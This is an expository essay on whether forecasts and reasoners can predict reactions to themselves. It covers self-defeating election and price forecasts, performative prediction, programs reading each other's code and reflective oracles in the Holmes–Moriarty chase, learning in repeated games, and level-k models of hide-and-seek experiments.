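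If a staircase graph of results against forecasts steps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, the best forecast misses by no more than the height of the step. The objection therefore matters only when many people switch together. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or less, but 45% if it is higher, because many of her supporters stay at home when they expect her to win. Every forecast then misses by more than 5 points. In the train chase, the step is the full height of the graph.

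Whether real steps are small depends on how voters behave, which no theorem can settle. Published election forecasts have sometimes come true, but those successes do not show whether voters reacted to the forecasts. The proof adds an explanation of how a forecast can succeed even when voters do react to it.

### Forecasts that give away information

A forecaster who knows something the public does not faces a different difficulty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a forecast must be statistically correct, meaning roughly that it gives the right probabilities for what will happen. Jordan found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

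An invented market shows one way this can happen. A forecaster knows whether the wheat harvest is good or bad, but buyers must plan before they find out. If they don't know, the price is 8 after a good harvest and 12 after a bad one. If they know in advance that the harvest is bad, they plan to eat other food, which lowers the price to 10. If they know in advance that it is good, they plan to buy more wheat, which raises the price to 10.

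Suppose the forecaster announces 8 in good years and 12 in bad ones. Buyers can work out the harvest from the announcement, so the price is 10 and the forecast is wrong. If he announces 10 every year, they learn nothing, so the price is 8 or 12 and he is wrong again. Any difference between his two announcements, however small, reveals the harvest, so the buyers' reaction jumps.

The forecaster can still be statistically correct by ignoring what he knows. If good and bad harvests are equally common, he can announce every year that the price is equally likely to be 8 or 12. This forecast comes true, but it uses very little data and is much less useful than the one he would like to give.

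Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct forecast exists "in most cases" of self-defeating forecasts. This claim seems plausible for cases like the election, where the forecast matters only because people react to its number. Jordan's result makes the claim much less safe for forecasts that also tell people something new about the world.

### Finding the forecast

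The invented pollster could find the correct forecast by repeatedly correcting himself. He first considers announcing 55%, and works out that this would produce 53%. Announcing 53% would produce 53.8%, and announcing 53.8% would produce 53.48%. The successive changes are −2, +0.8 and −0.32 points, each 0.4 times the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. Rochberg suggested that a power series, a sum of infinitely many terms, can often represent such a chain of reactions to reactions. Here the sum is 55 − 2 + 0.8 − 0.32 + …, which converges to the correct forecast of about 53.6%.

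The 1954 proofs don't depend on the corrections settling down like this. With 1.5 in place of 0.4 in the formula, and the share limited to between 0 and 100%, announcing 52% produces 52%, so a correct forecast exists. But a pollster who starts from 55% and corrects to each result gets 47.5%, then 58.75%, then about 41.9%, and eventually swings between 0 and 100%. To find the correct forecast, he has to solve the equation, which requires knowing the reaction curve.

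Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a model's predictions change the data used to train it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who trace the idea to the 1954 papers, show that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data react weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved.

The reaction curve may be very hard to learn. Rochberg cites a review of research on polls and early election results that found no evidence of large net effects on elections and only some evidence of small ones. But if the true figure in the formula were 0.02 instead of 0.4, a pollster who ignored the reaction and announced 55% would see the candidate get 54.9%. Ignoring the reaction causes a large error only when the reaction is strong, and a strong reaction should be easier to detect.

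### Whether people believe it

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe him. Each degree of belief produces a different reaction curve and so a different correct forecast. If only half the voters in the invented election believe polls, and the rest ignore them, the 0.4 becomes 0.2. Announcing 53.6% then produces a result of 54.3%, and the correct forecast is 54.2%. The error is small, but a stronger reaction would make it larger.

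The effect of disbelief also depends on what people want. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because they want to avoid each other. If they partly correct their expectations after each mistake, traffic settles into a split between the roads that does not depend on the forecast. A forecast of that split therefore comes true eventually, even if drivers doubted it at first.

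Depositors who fear a bank run are trackers, so if they fully believe a forecast of what most others will do, they do the same. A public forecast can be right here even when a correct private one was impossible, which reverses Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that private prediction is the hard part. The announcement itself determines what happens, so the forecaster is choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

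Palacio-Vera adds that no public forecast can be right if trackers only partly believe it. In his example, the forecaster knows that the share of a group who cooperate will be half of whatever he announces. He announces 7/8, and 7/16 cooperate. The claim is too strong, because under this rule a forecast that nobody will cooperate would come true.

### Being right on average

Perdomo shows that forecasters don't need to know the reaction curve if they can forecast many times and people keep reacting in the same way. They adjust their forecasts to past errors, and this works for outcomes within a bounded range even if the curve jumps. But they may have to choose among several forecasts at random, and they are right only on average.

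Forecasts can be right on average even when every one of them is wrong. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin before each of many train chases and announces Dover half the time. Holmes always does the opposite of the forecast, so he also goes to Dover half the time, and the average forecast matches the average result.

Perdomo's guarantees can be much stricter than this, but he shows that forecasts can meet them and still be useless. In his example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, and also passes much more demanding tests. But the event then happens about half the time, so these forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. If the forecaster had announced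 that the event would not happen, he would have been right 99% of the time.

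## Can two reasoners who know each other's methods predict each other?

In Morgenstern's chain of guesses, neither man knows how far ahead the other thinks. Koppl and Rosser removed that uncertainty in "All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind" (2002), whose title is a remark Moriarty makes to Holmes. They replaced the two men with computer programs, each of which receives the other's code before choosing a station, and claimed that even then no program always computes a best reply.

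### Programs that read each other's code

This claim has a direct proof. For any program for Holmes that reads the code it receives, tosses coins if it needs to, and always stops with an answer, we can write one for Moriarty that takes these steps.

1. It obtains a copy of its own code. (A result in computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that someone can write such a program.)
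2. It runs Holmes's program on that code, once for every way the coins could fall.
3. It goes to the station that Holmes is likelier to choose, or to Dover if the two are equally likely.

Step 2 finishes because Holmes's program always stops. Moriarty catches Holmes every time if Holmes's program tosses no coins, and at least half the time if it does toss coins. Either way, Moriarty goes to a definite station. Holmes's best reply is to go to the other station, but his program does so at most half the time.

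Holmes might try to predict Moriarty in turn by running Moriarty's program. But Moriarty's program would be running his, and neither would finish, so a Holmes program that always stops has to cut the simulation off at some point. Suppose it runs Moriarty's program for a billion steps and gets off at Canterbury if it has no answer by then. Moriarty's program has to work through those billion steps before it can do anything else, so Holmes gets no answer in time and gets off at Canterbury, where Moriarty is waiting.

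The second step of Koppl and Rosser's published proof seems to assume that the opponent's choice stays the same when one program replaces another, but the opponent reads the new code and may react to it. The direct proof avoids this problem by comparing the two men's stations in a single chase, without replacing either program. Because it considers no other program, it shows only that Holmes's program picks the wrong station, not that he should have used a different program. Against any program that always halts, this Moriarty catches Holmes at least half the time, so Holmes can do no better than toss a fair coin.

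A coin-tossing program is also among the simplest possible programs. It ignores Moriarty's code, and in the symmetric game, where only Holmes's survival counts, it guarantees him an even chance against any opponent. The theorem therefore doesn't change the 1944 solution. The coin must be real, because Moriarty receives Holmes's code but not the results of his tosses. If Holmes's program calculated "random" digits from a number stored in its code, Moriarty's program could calculate the same digits.

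### An oracle that answers questions about odds

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote his remark and look for a way around it. They give the players' programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The best-known kind determines whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. It would not help here, because Holmes and Moriarty would both be using it, and it cannot in general predict programs that do.

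A reflective oracle can predict a program, even one that consults the same oracle. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program chooses Dover with a probability greater than p. It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds, and it draws a new answer each time the question is asked.

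Letting the oracle answer at random prevents paradoxes. A program might ask the oracle whether its own chance of choosing Dover is above one half, then go to Canterbury if the answer is yes and to Dover if it is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of choosing Dover is exactly one half, and a random answer is allowed in that case.

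The train chase works the same way. With the payoffs from the 1944 book, each man's best reply changes at only one probability, 0.4 for one man and 0.6 for the other, so each program needs only one query.

- Moriarty's program asks whether Holmes's chance of choosing Dover is above 0.4. It goes to Dover if the answer is yes and to Canterbury if it is no.
- Holmes's program asks whether Moriarty's chance of choosing Dover is above 0.6. It goes to Canterbury if the answer is yes and to Dover if it is no.

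Holmes's chance must be exactly 0.4, because any other value would lead to the same contradiction as in Aumann and Brandenburger's argument about beliefs. The answer to his question is therefore random. The oracle may answer that question at random only if Moriarty's chance is exactly 0.6, so both chances match the 1944 solution.

In the graph of forecasts and results, Holmes's reaction curve jumped over the diagonal at 40%. The oracle is free to randomize its answer at the borderline, which fills in the jump, so the curve now crosses the diagonal. By asking about different values of p, each program can also estimate the other's odds to any precision, but it still cannot find out which station the other will choose. If Holmes's program asks the same question as Moriarty's, it gets its own random answer, which may differ from the one Moriarty's program gets.

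Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for any number of players with two choices each, and extend the method to more choices. They put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and each player's program asks whether a loaded coin comes up heads more than half the time. For Moriarty, the chance of heads is

(average payoff at Dover − average payoff at Canterbury + 1) / 2

This value is above one half exactly when Dover is the better choice. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, the formula gives (5q + 1)/6 for Moriarty, which exceeds one half when q is above 0.4. Players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

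The oracle that the two drivers on the narrow road share determines whether they keep left or right, so the choice of oracle takes the place of Morgenstern's arbitrary act. The oracle also sets the exact 60–40 odds, which Moriarty himself has no reason to prefer.

The trick that beat Holmes shows that no ordinary program can do the job of a reflective oracle for every question. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a second program that calculates the probability that the first will say yes when asked whether the second goes to Dover more than half the time. If that probability is at least one half, the second program always goes to Canterbury, so the first should never say yes. Otherwise the second always goes to Dover, so the first should always say yes.

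None of this matters for a single chase, because the oracle needs only two numbers, 0.4 and 0.6. The difficulty comes from asking for one oracle that works for all programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2016 proof that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Such guesses are of little use to Holmes, who has to decide before his train leaves Canterbury.

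### Learning the odds from experience

Real opponents rarely see each other's code, but they may learn about each other by playing repeatedly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players will learn to predict each other if each begins with a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Holmes considers a large set of strategies that Moriarty might use. If Moriarty reasons in the same way, his best strategy depends on his own beliefs about Holmes and may well lie outside that set.

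Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a set that contains every strategy a program can carry out using a shared reflective oracle. The best strategies for players with reasonable beliefs over this set are themselves in the set. If such players know the game and play it repeatedly, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round come to play roughly 50–50. The randomness comes from the oracle when both choices look equally good, not from any rule in the players' reasoning.

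Another result covers players who don't know the game, or even that they have opponents. These players need to experiment more than purely rational ones would. Each picks a theory of its surroundings at random, favoring more probable ones, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The probability that such a player's strategy is nearly a best reply approaches 1.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. It seems more plausible for the drivers, who both gain from a shared custom, than for Holmes and Moriarty, whose interests conflict.

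### When the payoffs are private

In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reach the opposite conclusion about learning. In their example, two people play Matching Pennies once a day. Depending on which sides the coins show, one player buys the other an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes any of these.

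In the general version, two players start from a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both to randomize among all their choices. Each payoff then changes by a small random amount, once, before play begins. The players know how these changes are distributed, but each sees only his own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, may care about the future to any degree short of weighing it equally with the present, and base their predictions only on past play. They need to predict only the probabilities of each other's moves, not the moves themselves, and may make occasional mistakes as long as their average squared error shrinks to zero.

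Foster and Young prove that if the changes to the payoffs are small enough, for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium. This holds with probability 1, whatever the players' initial beliefs and methods of learning.

The trouble arises in the train chase because Holmes doesn't know exactly how many points Moriarty loses if Holmes escapes cleanly, and a one-point difference can change Moriarty's choice. Suppose Moriarty has learned that Holmes goes to Dover 40% of the time. If Moriarty loses 50 points from a clean escape, Dover and Canterbury both average 40 points for him, and he is willing to draw lots. If he loses 51, Canterbury averages 39.6, so a perfectly rational Moriarty goes to Dover for certain. If he loses 49, Canterbury averages 40.4, so he goes there for certain.

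Two players who care only about the current round cannot predict each other if both make definite choices, for the reason Morgenstern gave, so mutual prediction requires at least one of them to randomise. A rational player randomises only if he expects exactly the same payoff from both choices. His forecast of the other player depends on past play and his initial beliefs. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so he can have only finitely many forecasts. His payoffs could be any numbers within a range, so the probability that they exactly balance one of those forecasts is zero.

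James Jordan had used this argument in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, which is much harder, because such players might respond to each other in complicated ways without ever randomising. They show that good prediction would still require a long run of rounds in which both players randomise, and that this almost never happens. In their manuscript's abstract, they write that somebody predicts badly in almost every period. In the published abstract, they write only "a positive fraction of the time", which fits the theorem better.

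This result is consistent with the one about oracles. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their setting does not allow arbitrary real numbers as changes to the payoffs, because there are only as many strategies as there are programs. Their oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two choices look exactly equal, a coincidence that has probability zero in Foster and Young's game.

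How far the theorem applies to real people depends on its assumption that the players are perfectly rational. In the example, a Moriarty whose escape cost is 51 loses less than a fifth of a point on average by continuing to draw lots at 60–40. If he doesn't care about so small a loss, Holmes can predict his odds quite well. The theorem also concerns prediction by the players, not by an outside observer. Foster and Young note that if two players of Matching Pennies each respond to the other's past frequencies, their long-run averages approach the equilibrium, even though neither learns to predict the other's next move.

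### Stopping after a few steps

Most people don't follow the chain of guesses very far. Economists describe this with level-k models, developed in the 1990s. A level-0 player does something simple without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player makes a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If a level-0 Holmes uses his ticket to Dover, a level-1 Moriarty follows him there, a level-2 Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and a level-3 Moriarty is waiting for him. Every player above level 0 reasons correctly from a belief about the other player that may be wrong.

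Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, trace the core idea of level-k thinking to the page of Morgenstern's 1928 book that contains the chase. They note that this predates the usual source, John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest. Morgenstern describes the steps and has a "still more clever" Moriarty take another. But he did not say where the reasoning starts or how many people stop at each step, and a level-k model needs both to make predictions. He used the chain to argue that there was no natural place to stop. Replies to replies are also older than Morgenstern, and Schipper and Zhou list the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 work as a form of the idea.

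Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, applied a level-k model to hide-and-seek experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller. In one experiment, a hider put a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker could open one box. This game is the symmetric chase with four boxes instead of two stations. In equilibrium, both players choose each box 25% of the time, so the seeker finds the prize 25% of the time. The choices of the 53 hiders and 62 seekers differed from this equilibrium.

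| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

The third box was the most popular with both groups. It is arguably the least noticeable, since the second is labeled B, unlike the others, and the other two are at the ends. A randomly chosen seeker would find a randomly chosen hider's prize 32% of the time. The hiders could have reduced this to 25% by choosing at random, or to 11% if they had known the seekers' habits and all used the last box.

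Rubinstein and his co-authors concluded that their subjects were hardly thinking strategically, but that does not explain why seekers chose the third box even more often than hiders did. Crawford and Iriberri assume that level-0 players favour the noticeable boxes, and that nobody actually plays at level 0; other players only imagine that someone does. The choices of higher-level players follow from these assumptions, with ties split evenly. The shares in the next table are estimates from six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers.

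| Level | Share of players | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | third box | either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or third box | third box |
| 3 | 24% | any box but the third | B or third box |
| 4 | 25% | either end | any box but the third |

All the level-1 hiders (19% of hiders) and half the level-2 hiders (another 16%) choose the third box, for a total of 35%. All the level-2 seekers (32% of seekers) and half the level-3 seekers (another 12%) choose it, for a total of 44%. The actual figures across the six versions were 37% and 46%. The model therefore explains the difference between hiders and seekers without assuming that one group is cleverer than the other.

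It is less clear how much of this success comes from a good choice of level 0. Some rival models fit the same data slightly better, including one in which players reach equilibrium but also like or dislike noticeable boxes. But when Crawford and Iriberri fitted each model to one version of the game and used it to predict the others, their own model predicted better than three of its four rivals.

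In 2014, Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo-Arjona and Robert Sugden found that a single level 0 could not explain both hide-and-seek and games in which both players want to match or both want to differ. In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) replies that even naive people can tell these games apart, and that people who want to match often ask what would be best for both to do, which is not level-k reasoning. This is a reasonable defence, but it limits the model to games like hide-and-seek. Crawford also acknowledges that even in hide-and-seek, the hiders in the 2014 experiments chose the end boxes somewhat more often than the third one.

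Schipper and Zhou prove that, given a suitable starting belief, level-1 reasoning can justify any choice that survives unlimited reasoning about the other player's rationality. In the chase, both stations survive such reasoning. A level-1 Moriarty goes to Dover if he expects Holmes to use his ticket and to Canterbury if he expects Holmes to get off early, so we can't use the model to predict his choice without first specifying what Holmes would do without thinking.
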